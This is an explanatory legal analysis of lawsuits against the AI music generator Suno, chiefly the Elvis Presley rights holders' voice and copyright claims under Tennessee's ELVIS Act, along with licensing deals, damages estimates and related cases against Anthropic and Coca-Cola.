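Much of Tennessee's law on this subject comes from disputes over Presley. After he died in 1977, a Memphis foundation raised money for a bronze statue of him by giving pewter replicas to donors of $25 or more. The company that held the licence to his image objected. In *Memphis Development Foundation v. Factors* (1980), the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee ruled for the foundation, holding that the right of publicity ended at death.

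State legislators reversed that rule in 1984. Their Personal Rights Protection Act made a person's name, photograph and likeness property that owners can sell and heirs can inherit. In 1987 a state appeals court held in *Elvis Presley International Memorial Foundation v. Crowell* that the right also survived death under Tennessee's judge-made common law.

Under the 1984 act, the right lasts ten years after death whether or not anybody uses it. It then continues for as long as its owner uses it commercially, and ends after two years without use. It could therefore last forever, whereas some of the state laws in Isbell's case set fixed limits. Presley's ten years ran out in August 1987, so the Elvis companies' right now depends on continuous commercial use since then. That should be easy to prove, because his house is a major tourist attraction and his face is on a great deal of merchandise.

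The ELVIS Act added voices to this law. *엘비스 측 "수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위"…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* (송, 2026) reports that legislators passed it unanimously, Governor Bill Lee signed it in a Nashville honky-tonk on 21 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 July. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Mitch Glazier, who runs the record labels' trade association, spoke at the signing. The act defines a voice as a sound readily identifiable and attributable to a particular person, including simulations. Congress has considered a similar federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, for three years without passing it.

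Suno could argue that Presley had no statutory right in his voice to leave to anyone, because the law did not cover voices until 47 years after he died. A federal judge in New York accepted a comparable argument about Marilyn Monroe in *Shaw Family Archives v. CMG Worldwide* (2007), ruling that her will could not pass on a publicity right that did not exist when she died. The Elvis companies can reply that Tennessee's statute gives the right directly to the heirs and their successors, and covers people who died before 1984.

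The common-law count gives them a second answer. If judges had always protected a person's identity in general, Presley's voice was part of his estate, and the ELVIS Act only confirmed it. The common law could also cover Suno's first year of business, from July 2023 until the act took effect. But *Crowell* was a dispute over Presley's name, so the court would have to decide whether the common-law right extends to an imitated voice.

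### Three ways to violate the ELVIS Act

The Elvis companies invoke three provisions of the act, each banning a different kind of conduct. They need to win on only one for count 1 to succeed.

The oldest of the three covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's identity, without consent, to advertise or sell goods or services. It would clearly apply if Suno had advertised itself with an imitation of Presley, but the published accounts do not mention any such advertisement. The Elvis companies may have to argue that Suno uses his voice to sell subscriptions because being able to generate it makes the service more attractive. A judge might find that too indirect, since most subscribers presumably want something else.

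A second provision, added in 2024, covers anyone who publishes, performs, distributes or otherwise makes a person's voice available to the public while knowing that the person, or whoever now owns the right, has not authorised it. This provision fits the case better because it doesn't require advertising and applies even to a single song. The main question is whether Suno makes a song available "to the public" when it delivers the file to the one user who asked for it. Public availability is easier to show for songs people have shared on Suno's public pages than for songs the plaintiffs generated privately as evidence.

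The third provision applies to suppliers of software or services whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. Costa correctly says that the act extended liability to companies that supply the tools, but does not mention that the tools must have this primary purpose or function.

An app called "Sing Like Elvis" would fall under the provision, and so would a voice model trained only on Presley's records and posted online. Suno generates music of every kind, so imitating Presley is a tiny part of what it does, even if it can do so perfectly. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), a copyright case that raised a related problem, the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for its customers' copying because the machine had substantial lawful uses. That decision does not govern a Tennessee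 statute, but a judge may find the comparison helpful.

The Elvis companies might respond by focusing on requests that contain Presley's name and arguing that the software's function at that moment is to produce his voice. They might also argue that "primary" applies only to "purpose", so that any tool with the function of producing someone's voice is covered. That reading would make the word "primary" nearly useless and could cover ordinary audio software. The third provision therefore looks like the weakest part of count 1, unless discovery turns up something built specifically to reproduce named singers.

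### The recorded examples

The plaintiffs submitted almost 50 recordings that they say infringe Presley's likeness and their copyrights. Some are videos of Suno's platform producing songs in a voice like his. The plaintiffs call these "synthetic and unlicensed uses" of his voice and likeness, and say there are "hundreds to thousands more like it", according to Vermeer. The Raleigh plaintiffs added three samples that they say infringe their own compositions.

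Press accounts describe the tests only in outline. The plaintiffs allege that in October 2026 Suno produced an Elvis-like vocal from lyrics that contained his name. According to 송, their lawyer, Richard Busch, also wrote that entering a musician's name, such as Elvis, in Suno's "Create" feature yields songs with recognisable features of that musician's voice. The Raleigh samples concern words and music, so they could support a copyright claim even if the vocals did not resemble any particular singer's.

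By October, Suno had already retired its older models, so anyone using the public service was using v6, which Suno says it trained without Sony's recordings. V6 may have learned Presley's way of singing from impersonators whose songs were in the licensed catalogues, or from users' data. Universal and Sony would say it learned from Suno's older models. The source matters to their lawsuit, but much less to the Elvis companies, because the ELVIS Act covers a simulated voice however it was made.

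The rest of the prompt also matters. If the October lyrics came with a request for 1950s rock and roll and a deep male voice with vibrato, the name may have had little effect on the output. The plaintiffs could check this by running the same lyrics and style with and without the name.

The identity claims depend on whether listeners recognize the voice as Presley's. The plaintiffs say it is "readily identifiable" as his, which follows the wording of the act. They describe a "warm velvety resonance" and a technique that shifted within a single song. Suno can reply that this is a style that singers have been borrowing since 1956. But Presley's many imitators may also help the plaintiffs' case. Listeners generally know at once whom an impersonator is imitating, so a simulation does not have to be perfect to be identifiable.

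The recordings are less decisive on copyright. "Can't Help Falling in Love", one of the songs in the case, takes its main melody from "Plaisir d'amour", an 18th-century French song that anyone may use. A Suno track that repeated only that melody would be poor evidence of infringement, but one that also repeated the 1961 lyrics or the new music in the middle section would be much better evidence.

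### Suno's safeguards against imitation

Suno responded to the lawsuit by saying that it bans prompts for specific artists and songs and screens uploads. It said it would "continue to add new safeguards that protect artists and our users", Henderson reported. The plaintiffs argue that the almost 50 recordings contradict this account. In Isbell's case, Suno has said that artists' names work as shorthand for a genre. The Presley plaintiffs call that claim "unequivocally false", according to Costa.

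Both sides could be partly right. Suno may block "Elvis Presley" as a style but accept the name in lyrics. Filtering lyrics is harder because a name there often has an innocent purpose. The Dire Straits song "Calling Elvis," for example, does not imitate him, and rejecting every lyric that contains a musician's name would block unobjectionable songs like it. It would be better to accept the lyric but keep the name from influencing the voice. Suno says its current models turn artists' names into general descriptions, but it is unclear whether they also do this with names in lyrics.

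Suno has a separate precaution for its Voices feature, which lets users train a vocal model on recordings of themselves. According to The Verge Today's *Ai music suno udio art lawsuit* (2026), users must speak a verification phrase to prevent them from uploading someone else's singing, but it may be possible to fool this check. The feature is a more obvious way to imitate a chosen singer than a text prompt, although the published accounts do not suggest that the plaintiffs used it.

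These safeguards all check what the user submits, and none of them, as Suno describes them, tests whether the finished song sounds like a particular person. Suno could use speaker-recognition software to compare each generated vocal with reference recordings and reject close matches. This would sometimes block an original voice that resembled a famous one.

It would also require Suno to keep measurements of the voices it wanted to protect, and Isbell and his fellow plaintiffs are already suing the company under an Illinois law that requires consent for voiceprints. Suno could get consent by asking singers to register their voices. The Elvis companies would have good reason to agree, but the system would not protect musicians who did not know about it.

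The safeguards may be relevant to what Suno knew. Two of the three provisions require the defendant to know that the use of a voice or likeness is unauthorised, and a company that blocks the name "Elvis" presumably does not think it has a licence. But sincere efforts to stop imitation make it harder to portray Suno as having set out to steal Presley's voice.

### Whether Suno or its user makes the voice

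Suno is likely to argue that its users are responsible for any imitation because they choose the prompts. Responsibility may vary from one recording to the next. If a user wrote a verse that mentioned Elvis and received his voice without asking for it, the imitation came mainly from Suno's software. A user who spent an hour adjusting a description until the singer sounded exactly like him contributed much more. The Munich judges made a similar distinction in GEMA's case.

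The ELVIS Act makes this defence less useful than it is in copyright. A person can violate the act by distributing or transmitting a voice that someone else created, so Suno could be liable for delivering the song even if a court decided that the user had made it. Suno would still have to know that the use was unauthorised. That could be hard to prove for one song among the millions on its servers, but easier once the Elvis companies had complained about it.

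Suno might also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from many claims over material that other people provide. The law has an exception for intellectual property, but the federal appeals court that covers California held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception applies only to federal rights, so in California section 230 can block a state publicity claim over something a user posted. But Suno's model generates the singing from text that users supply, which makes this defense harder. It has a better chance for songs in which a user uploaded the vocals and Suno only hosted the result.

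### Tennessee law in a California court

The plaintiffs have asked a federal judge in California to apply Tennessee law to a company based in Massachusetts. They can do this because federal courts regularly decide state-law claims, using the rules of the state where they sit to choose which state's law applies.

Those rules generally apply the law of the place where a person lived to publicity rights after death. When Marilyn Monroe's representatives tried to use California's law, the appeals court for the western states held in *Milton H. Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012) that she had been a resident of New York, which did not recognise such a right for someone who died in 1962. The same approach helps Presley's rights holders because he lived and died in Memphis, so Tennessee law should decide whether his right survived and who owns it.

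It is less certain that Tennessee law should also govern what Suno does elsewhere. A user in Oregon can generate an Elvis-like song with software that a Massachusetts company runs, and neither the user nor the company has much connection to Tennessee. The Elvis companies can argue that the injury occurs in Memphis, where the property and its value are. Suno can argue that one state should not set the rules for the whole country, and that the act should apply only to songs that reach people in Tennessee. If a court accepted Suno's argument, the damages would be considerably lower, but the claim would probably survive.

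California law protects celebrities for 70 years after their deaths, and in 2024 the state extended that protection to digital replicas. The plaintiffs did not sue under this law, perhaps because the Tennessee act covers suppliers of technology and has no fixed time limit. If the judge decided that California law governed the imitations, the plaintiffs could try to add a claim under it.

Suno may ask to move this case to Massachusetts, as it may in Eight Mile Style's lawsuit, but a transfer would not necessarily change this analysis. When a federal court transfers a case for convenience, the new judge normally applies the state law that the first judge would have applied.

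### First Amendment limits

The ELVIS Act exempts news reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. A comedian would have a good defence for a song in which a synthetic Elvis complained about AI, but a straightforward love song in his voice that doesn't comment on him fits none of these categories very well.

Suno can still invoke the Constitution directly, because music is protected speech and a state cannot remove that protection by listing only a few exceptions in its law. Its argument is strongest against the provision on making a voice available to the public, which applies even to songs that don't advertise anything. Read literally, that provision could cover a tribute singer who releases a free recording. Courts sometimes interpret a broad law narrowly to avoid such results.

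Presley's representatives brought a similar case, *Estate of Presley v. Russen* (1981), against the producer of "The Big El Show", a stage act in which a performer dressed, moved and sang like Presley. A federal judge in New Jersey acknowledged that the show was entertainment but found that it mainly exploited Presley's likeness and added little of its own, so the First Amendment did not protect it from the right-of-publicity claim.

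The appeals court that covers Tennessee was more generous in *ETW v. Jireh Publishing* (2003). It protected an artist who had sold prints showing Tiger Woods at the Masters golf tournament, because the artist had combined several images into a new work that expressed something about the event. These decisions suggest that much depends on what the user or Suno adds. A Suno track with original words and music adds more than an impersonator who sings Presley's hits. But the voice, which the Elvis companies object to, may be the least altered part of the song.

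A judge could avoid some of these questions by accepting the pre-emption defence that Suno has already raised against Isbell. The Presley plaintiffs are better placed than Isbell to resist that defence where they complain about audible imitations. But their statements that Suno has "stolen" Presley's identity and stored it on its servers sound more like a claim about copying, and Suno will probably quote them.

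### Johnny Cash's estate against Coca-Cola

Another lawsuit under the ELVIS Act involves a human imitator. Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola in November 2025 over a national advertising campaign that began that August. The estate alleges that the company's advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer so that the vocals would sound "as close as possible" to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash’s Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025).

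Legislators passed the act in response to AI, but it also applies to human soundalikes, according to Complete Music Update's *Johnny Cash estate uses ELVIS Act to sue Coke over tribute act*. The act's definition of a voice supports that reading because it includes any simulation and does not mention software.

The Cash estate has the more conventional case. It objects to one advertisement and alleges that the people who made it chose a singer to imitate Cash. Bette Midler and Tom Waits won their cases on similar facts long before the ELVIS Act existed. Coca-Cola cannot blame a customer for the voice, and using a voice to sell drinks clearly falls under the act's provision on advertising. In the Suno case, the request for Elvis came from whoever typed the prompt, and that person might not have been selling anything.

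The estate wants damages for copyright infringement and an injunction to keep the advertisement off television, according to The Licensing Letter. The reference to copyright is probably a mistake, at least for the voice.

The status of the Cash estate's case is unclear. Reports from late 2025 cover its filing, and accounts of the Presley lawsuit a year later do not mention a ruling. A decision for the Cash estate would help the Elvis companies if it confirmed that the act protects a dead singer against nationwide use of his simulated voice. It would not help them much on the supply of technology or on a company's responsibility when its users write the prompts.

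### Damages, deletion and disclosure

The plaintiffs want damages, an injunction against further infringement and an order to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in datasets. They have also asked for a complete record of Suno's training data, according to So. With it, they could establish which of the 859 songs Suno used, and other music owners would be very interested if it became public.

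Any award on the two Tennessee counts would be in addition to the federal maximum of about $152 million, and no comparable formula exists for calculating it. The ELVIS Act lets the owner recover its actual losses and the profits from the violation. The Elvis companies could calculate their losses from the fees they charge for authorised uses of Presley's identity. Suno's profits from imitating him would be much harder to isolate, because subscribers pay for the whole service.

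The plaintiffs also accuse Suno of acting "intentionally, maliciously and fraudulently". The wording closely follows Tennessee's test for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and can exceed the actual loss. To win them, the plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in a civil case.

Deleting songs from a dataset is technically simple, but it does not change a model that Suno has already trained. To remove the influence of 859 songs reliably, Suno might have to retrain the model without them. Copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model itself if it counts as a copy. The Munich judges took that view of memorised songs, but an American court would make its own decision.

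Even that would not necessarily remove Presley's voice, because a new model could learn a similar one from recordings Suno had licensed from tribute singers. An order forbidding the imitation itself would therefore help the Elvis companies more than one about training data. Such an order would be difficult to write because the judge would have to define how closely a song may resemble Presley. Suno would also need a reliable way to detect songs that came too close.

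Deletion is unlikely soon because Suno has to preserve evidence for several lawsuits, and a court would normally order destruction only after a final judgment.

### The Presley rights holders' lawsuit against Anthropic

Two weeks before they sued Suno, the Presley rights holders sued Anthropic. They filed that case in northern California on 23 October 2026 and accuse the company of training its models on Presley's songs without permission, according to Direct Input Music Magazine's *Elvis Presley’s Music Owners Sue Anthropic in $41 Million AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). They list 274 songs and demand $41 million, figures that Kreps (2026) also reports in *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*. The demand matches the maximum damages for wilful infringement of every listed song.

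The case is about copyright and includes no claim over Presley's voice. Claude is mainly a text system and does not sing, so it can repeat the words of "All Shook Up" without imitating anyone's voice. The relevant part of each composition also differs, because a language model learns from lyrics, while Suno's model learns from audio that also contains the melody.

That makes the case against Anthropic simpler to try, because the judge would not have to consider Tennessee law, compare voices or decide what a listener would recognise. But if the court found that training on lyrics was fair use, most of the rights holders' case against Anthropic would probably fail. The same finding in the Suno lawsuit would leave the Elvis companies free to pursue both of their claims over his voice.

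## Why the licences did not end the lawsuits

Music owners have filed at least nine lawsuits against Suno since it signed its first licence, with Warner Music Group, in November 2025. The Presley and Eminem rights holders sued after Suno had also signed with BMG and Believe. The licences settled some disputes, but only with the companies that signed them, and they may not have settled all of those companies' claims.

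### A licence binds only its parties

Warner can promise not to sue Suno over the music it controls, but it can't make that promise for Universal, Round Hill or Eight Mile Style.

The record companies' behaviour fits this explanation closely. Warner settled with Suno and Udio within about a week of each other and left both cases (Varona, 2025, *Warner Music, Suno Settle AI Suit, Unveil Partnership*). Universal has settled only with Udio and is still suing Suno, while Sony is suing both.

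Jason Isbell and his fellow plaintiffs make a similar point about Warner's deal, which promises artists control over their names and voices. They say the promise protects only participating rights holders and the creators associated with them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*. Isbell is in neither group, so the promise does not cover him.

Co-ownership is a partial exception. BMG co-owns the composition "Johnny B. Goode", so Suno may now have permission to use it, but Universal is still suing over Chuck Berry's recording.

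### A label cannot license rights it does not own

Suno and Udio have relied on the difference between compositions and recordings in their defence. When the labels cited an output that resembled Frank Sinatra's "My Way", Udio replied that none of them owned the composition, according to *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*. By the same argument, a settlement with the labels would be worth less, because they can't license a composition they don't own.

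Labels' rights over voices are less clear. Recording contracts commonly let a label use an artist's name and picture to promote the records. Most older contracts predate software that could imitate a singer, and a promotion clause probably doesn't cover a synthetic voice. Warner apparently didn't want to rely on such a clause, since it let its artists decide whether their voices could be used in new AI music.

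### Who owns "Can't Help Falling in Love"

Presley recorded "Can't Help Falling in Love" in 1961 for the film *Blue Hawaii*. The recording, the composition and his voice have different owners.

RCA Victor released the recording, and RCA is now a Sony label. A company called BMG owned RCA for part of the time in between, but the BMG that licensed Suno is a newer business that did not keep Presley's catalogue. So none of Suno's three announced licences appears to cover this recording. Sony is suing Suno, but the main text of the *First Amended Complaint* names no Presley recording. The labels list the works they are suing over in an exhibit.

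Hugo Peretti, Luigi Creatore and George David Weiss wrote the song. It is part of the Presley case against Suno and also the one against Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Elvis Presley Estate Licensor Sues Anthropic Over Songs* (2026). The plaintiffs in the Anthropic case include a Creatore trust and trusts of the Aberbach family, whose company ran Presley's music publishing, according to PayAuthors' *Elvis song owners' complaint against Anthropic is now public* (2026). It is less clear who holds Peretti's and Weiss's shares. If a publisher of either writer licensed Suno, Suno could have permission to use the composition in new models without the Presley plaintiffs' agreement.

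The Elvis companies claim the rights to his voice under Tennessee law. One of them, ABG EPE IP, is also a plaintiff in the Anthropic case, which is only about songs, so it appears to have an interest in the compositions too.

A settlement with any one of these owners would leave the others free to sue:

- If Sony settled, it would give up its claim over any training copy of the 1961 recording. The song's owners could still sue over the same audio file, because it also contains their composition, and the Elvis companies could still sue over imitations of his voice.
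- If the song's owners settled, Suno could generate new versions of the song without infringing the composition. It would still need Sony's permission to use the 1961 recording and the Elvis companies' permission to imitate the singer.
- If the Elvis companies licensed his voice, Suno could offer an Elvis singer for original songs. Having him sing "Can't Help Falling in Love" would require a deal with the song's owners as well.

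Money from a Sony settlement might not reach the Elvis companies. In 1973 RCA paid $5.4 million to buy out future royalties on everything Presley had recorded by then. Unless later contracts changed that, the companies have a strong financial reason to sue over his voice themselves.

Even licensed training data could leave some rights unlicensed. Suppose a tribute singer records a cover of a Presley song, releases it through TuneCore and opts in to Suno's programme. Suno would have permission to use that recording, but the singer has no right to license the composition or Presley's voice.

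Who can sue also varies by country. US copyright in the 1961 recording lasts until 2067, but protection in the European Union has expired. Sony therefore could not sue there over a copy of the recording, though the song's owners still could.

### New models and old claims

A licence permits the use of music, usually from the date of the contract, and does not by itself release claims over past use. A company can therefore license its music for a new model and keep its right to sue over an old one.

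Among the known deals, Warner's ended its lawsuit and BMG's resolved Suno's earlier use of BMG's music, but Believe's may have let it keep its past claims.

The release of v6 changes little for owners who have not signed licences, because they can still sue over the copies Suno made to train its older models.

In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic paid authors for its past use of pirated books. Unlike a licence for future models, the settlement gave the company no permission to train on those books in future, and the authors kept any claims over what its models generate.

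### The licences as evidence of a market

The remaining plaintiffs can use Suno's licences against its fair use defence, as evidence that there is a market for training rights.

A working licensing market can affect the outcome of a copyright case. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. Publishers had by then set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy, so the court counted the lost fees as harm. Universal and Sony can argue that Suno's deals have made AI licensing similarly practical.

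V6 may strengthen that argument. Suno calls it the company's best model yet and says it contains no data from Universal or Sony, which makes it harder to claim that a good music generator has to be trained on everyone's recordings without permission. But this point is awkward for the labels to use, because they also allege that Suno built v6 with the help of models trained on their music.

Suno can cite *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to use "Oh, Pretty Woman" in a parody and went ahead after the publisher refused. The Supreme Court held that the request did not count against fair use, since the group might have wanted to avoid a lawsuit. Suno may have bought licences for the same reason. Federal evidence rules also restrict the use of a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid, but the labels could say they are using Warner's deal to prove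 that a licensing market exists.

Believe's deal may be better evidence on this point because Believe had not sued. But Believe had been blocking the distribution of songs made with Suno, so Suno may have paid partly for access to streaming services. Without the contracts, it is impossible to tell how much of the price in any of the three deals was for training.

Suno collected much of its data in 2023 and 2024, before it had any of these licences, and can argue that no licensing market existed then. According to the labels' complaint, chief executive Mikey Shulman said in March 2024 that he was waiting for the licensing climate to become "a little less uncertain" before letting users generate replicas of real artists. The remark concerned outputs rather than training, but it suggests that he already expected some kind of licensing market to develop.

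### What the plaintiffs say about their reasons

The Presley plaintiffs say they are protecting their property. Their representative, Lark-Marie Antón, called Presley's name, image, likeness and music "among the most valuable intellectual property assets in the world", Henderson reported. The plaintiffs also object in their complaint that Suno competes with them "without license, permission, or payment", according to So.

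Poseidon Wave Media, the company behind the instrumental duo The American Dollar, alleges that Suno contributed to a drop of nearly 80% in its licensing income, according to Radio Facts' *Suno Faces Another Copyright Suit Over the American Dollar Catalog*. Instrumental music for films and advertisements may be especially easy to replace with AI music, because the buyer often wants a mood rather than a particular artist. The duo would still have to show that its customers switched to Suno rather than leaving for another reason.

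Isbell and his co-plaintiffs want a share of Suno's revenue. They cite a projection that it will reach $1 billion by 2028, and say the musicians whose identities Suno used will receive none of it unless a court intervenes.

Universal and Sony say they are not trying to stop AI music altogether. They write in their complaint that AI companies and human musicians can have a "sustainable, complementary relationship" through licensing, and that Suno should have to buy licences as other companies have.

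### Other likely reasons

One reason for the lawsuits, which the plaintiffs have not given, is bargaining power. Complete Music Update's *Damages in major label lawsuit against Suno could top $9 billion* (2026) argues that rights holders are using the risk of enormous damages to push AI companies into licences, and that this pressure helped produce Udio's deals with Universal and Warner. The labels say they lengthened their list of recordings because Suno would not tell them what it had copied, and both explanations could be true. The pressure on Suno may have been weaker because its investors were prepared for lawsuits. One of them, Antonio Rodriguez, called being sued by the labels "the risk we had to underwrite".

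The three-year time limit for copyright claims is probably another reason the lawsuits continued. If the limit runs from the copying, claims over the last downloads that Suno described to the Munich court, from the first half of 2024, will expire by mid-2027. If it runs from when owners should have discovered the infringement, a judge could count from Suno's admissions in August 2024, which would give owners until August 2027. The fair use ruling in the labels' first case may not come until autumn 2027 or later, so an owner who waited for it could lose the right to sue.

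This explains why owners would not want to wait for that ruling, but not why so many sued in the second half of 2026. The information that had become public by then explains that better. A music publishers' trade body gave *Billboard* evidence in September 2025 that Suno had copied music from YouTube, and the leaked code followed in July 2026. A new plaintiff could sue with much better evidence than the labels had in 2024. After Judge Saylor's August rulings, a judge was also less likely to dismiss a circumvention claim at the outset.

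The two November complaints also share lawyers, so the second would have taken much less work than the first.

### The claims compared

The claims against Suno differ in ways that affect both its defences and what a settlement needs to cover.

| Right | Typical plaintiff | Act attacked | Main defence | Can fair use answer it? | Remedy | Leading Suno case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Publisher, songwriter or collecting society | Training copies, and outputs that repeat melody or lyrics | Fair use; the user made the output | Yes, but less easily for an output that closely copies a song | Damages and an injunction | GEMA, which won in Munich; Round Hill in the US |
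| Recording | Record label | Training copies | Fair use | Yes | Damages and an injunction | Universal and Sony |
| Right of publicity | Performer, heirs or their company | Use of a name or imitation of a voice | Free speech; pre-emption | No | Losses, profits and sometimes punitive damages | Presley for voice; Isbell for names |
| Biometric privacy | Singer | Storing a voiceprint without written consent | The data does not identify a singer | No | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater | Isbell |
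| Ban on circumvention | Owner of a composition or recording | Bypassing YouTube's protection | The protection controls copying, not access | Probably not | $200 to $2,500 per act | Universal and Sony |
| Rights information | Owner of a composition or recording | Removing the names of writers and owners | Suno removed nothing, or did not mean to hide infringement | Indirectly, if there was no infringement to hide | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | Eight Mile Style |

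If Suno won completely on fair use, it would defeat most of the American copyright claims over training, but it would still have to defend itself against the others.

### The sums at stake

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* is a more realistic comparison than the legal maximum. It came to about $3,100 a book, roughly 2% of the most a court can award for wilful infringement. The table applies that rate to the main American cases, counting only copyright infringement.

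| Case | Works listed | Minimum ($750 each) | *Bartz* rate ($3,100 each) | Wilful maximum ($150,000 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, 2024 | 560 | $420,000 | $1.7 million | $84 million |
| Universal and Sony, 2026 | 60,202 | $45.2 million | $187 million | $9.03 billion |
| Presley plaintiffs | 859 | $644,250 | $2.7 million | $129 million |
| Round Hill | 500 | $375,000 | $1.6 million | $75 million |
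| Eight Mile Style | 269 | $201,750 | $830,000 | $40.4 million |

At the *Bartz* rate, the two November lawsuits would together bring only about $3.5 million in infringement damages, less than a week of Suno's revenue at its February level. The Presley plaintiffs' identity claims could be worth more than their copyright claims. Eight Mile Style has no identity claim, and even its full demand of $47.7 million is small compared with the labels' second case.

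Round Hill is demanding up to $1 billion, a figure that depends on works it has not yet listed. At the *Bartz* rate, all 31,237 of its compositions and recordings would be worth roughly $97 million.

The comparison is only a rough guide. Anthropic was paying for having pirated books, not for training on them. Suno took much of its music from YouTube, where the owners had often posted it themselves, and a judge or jury might consider that less serious. But Suno's products compete with music more directly than Claude competes with books, which could support a higher award.

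### Why awards could be far below the maximum

Suno can argue that any infringement was not wilful because it sincerely and reasonably believed its training was fair use, a defence two federal judges have accepted for language models. If that argument succeeded, the lower limit of $30,000 in damages per work would reduce the maximum in the labels' second case to about $1.8 billion.

Late registration will exclude some music, although the law allows a three-month grace period for newly published works. This should matter less to the Presley plaintiffs than to independent musicians. American compositions published before 1964 lost their copyright unless the owner renewed it with the Copyright Office, so any of Presley's early hits still under copyright should have a registration.

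The owner of a pre-1972 recording can claim statutory damages only for infringement that occurs more than 90 days after the Copyright Office adds the recording to its public index. The labels say they have filed the necessary schedules, but Suno can check whether they filed them early enough.

These conditions can greatly shrink a claim, as they did in *Bartz*. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies, but fewer than half a million works qualified for payment after the lawyers removed duplicates and books without a timely registration. No court is likely to award the trillions in damages that Complete Music Update says Suno could face for training on tens of millions of tracks. The arithmetic is correct, but many of those tracks are probably duplicates or unregistered.

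Courts also disagree about what counts as one work. The American Dollar's case covers 236 recordings and compositions under 164 registrations. The maximum would be $35.4 million if the court counted each recording and composition as a work, and $24.6 million if it counted each registration as one. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* reports that the company seeks either the maximum for each work or its actual losses and Suno's profits.

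The duo sued in New York, where precedent could reduce the number of awards further. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the appeals court that covers New York allowed only one award for each album because the owners had released the songs as albums. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it allowed only one award for a song's recording and composition together. The appeals courts that cover Massachusetts and California have focused more on whether each work has independent economic value. That approach favours the labels and the Presley plaintiffs, since most songs are available to stream separately.

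Juries can still award far more than the *Bartz* rate. In *Sony BMG v. Tenenbaum* (2013), the appeals court that covers Massachusetts upheld a $675,000 award against a student who had downloaded and shared 30 songs. At the same rate of $22,500 per song, Universal and Sony would receive $12.6 million in their first case and about $1.35 billion in their second. Because Suno is a business with substantial revenue, it may have trouble persuading a jury to treat it more leniently than a student.

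### Licensing and fair use together

Suno has kept arguing fair use since it began signing licences, most recently in the answer it filed on 20 October, according to PayAuthors. It does not see signing licences and claiming fair use as contradictory. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that training v6 without Universal's and Sony's data was partly about "getting our partners and the industry more comfortable".

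That position is reasonable up to a point. A licence can give Suno things that fair use cannot, including clean audio files, cooperation from distributors, permission to use an artist's voice and an end to a lawsuit. A company might pay for these while believing it could legally train on the music without a licence. But for v6, Suno has paid for at least some of the permission it says it did not need for its earlier models.

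### Will Suno sign more licences?

Asked whether more deals would follow, Brody said, "That is absolutely our goal." Suno has good reasons to want them. If it saw even a 10% chance of losing $1.8 billion to the labels, its expected loss would be about $180 million, more than half a year's revenue at its February rate. Investors and business partners may also prefer a company without a multibillion-dollar claim against it.

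The music companies also have reasons to negotiate. They could lose on fair use, and would then have much less to license. Universal's licences to Udio and Spotify suggest that it objects to Suno's terms rather than to AI music in general. Music Business Worldwide reports that Spotify extended its remix project to Merlin, the independent labels' agency, in August 2026.

Universal's disagreement with Suno over downloads is harder to settle than a dispute over price. V6 may also have made Suno less eager to compromise, since Suno says it works well without Universal's or Sony's catalogue.

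The Presley case may be easier to settle with a licensing deal than its angry language suggests. Authentic Brands Group, which controls the Elvis companies, makes its money by licensing famous names, and Suno is developing products based on individual artists who agree to take part. An authorised AI version of Elvis's voice would suit both businesses. Fans would presumably want it to sing "Can't Help Falling in Love", so Suno would also need permission from the song's owners.
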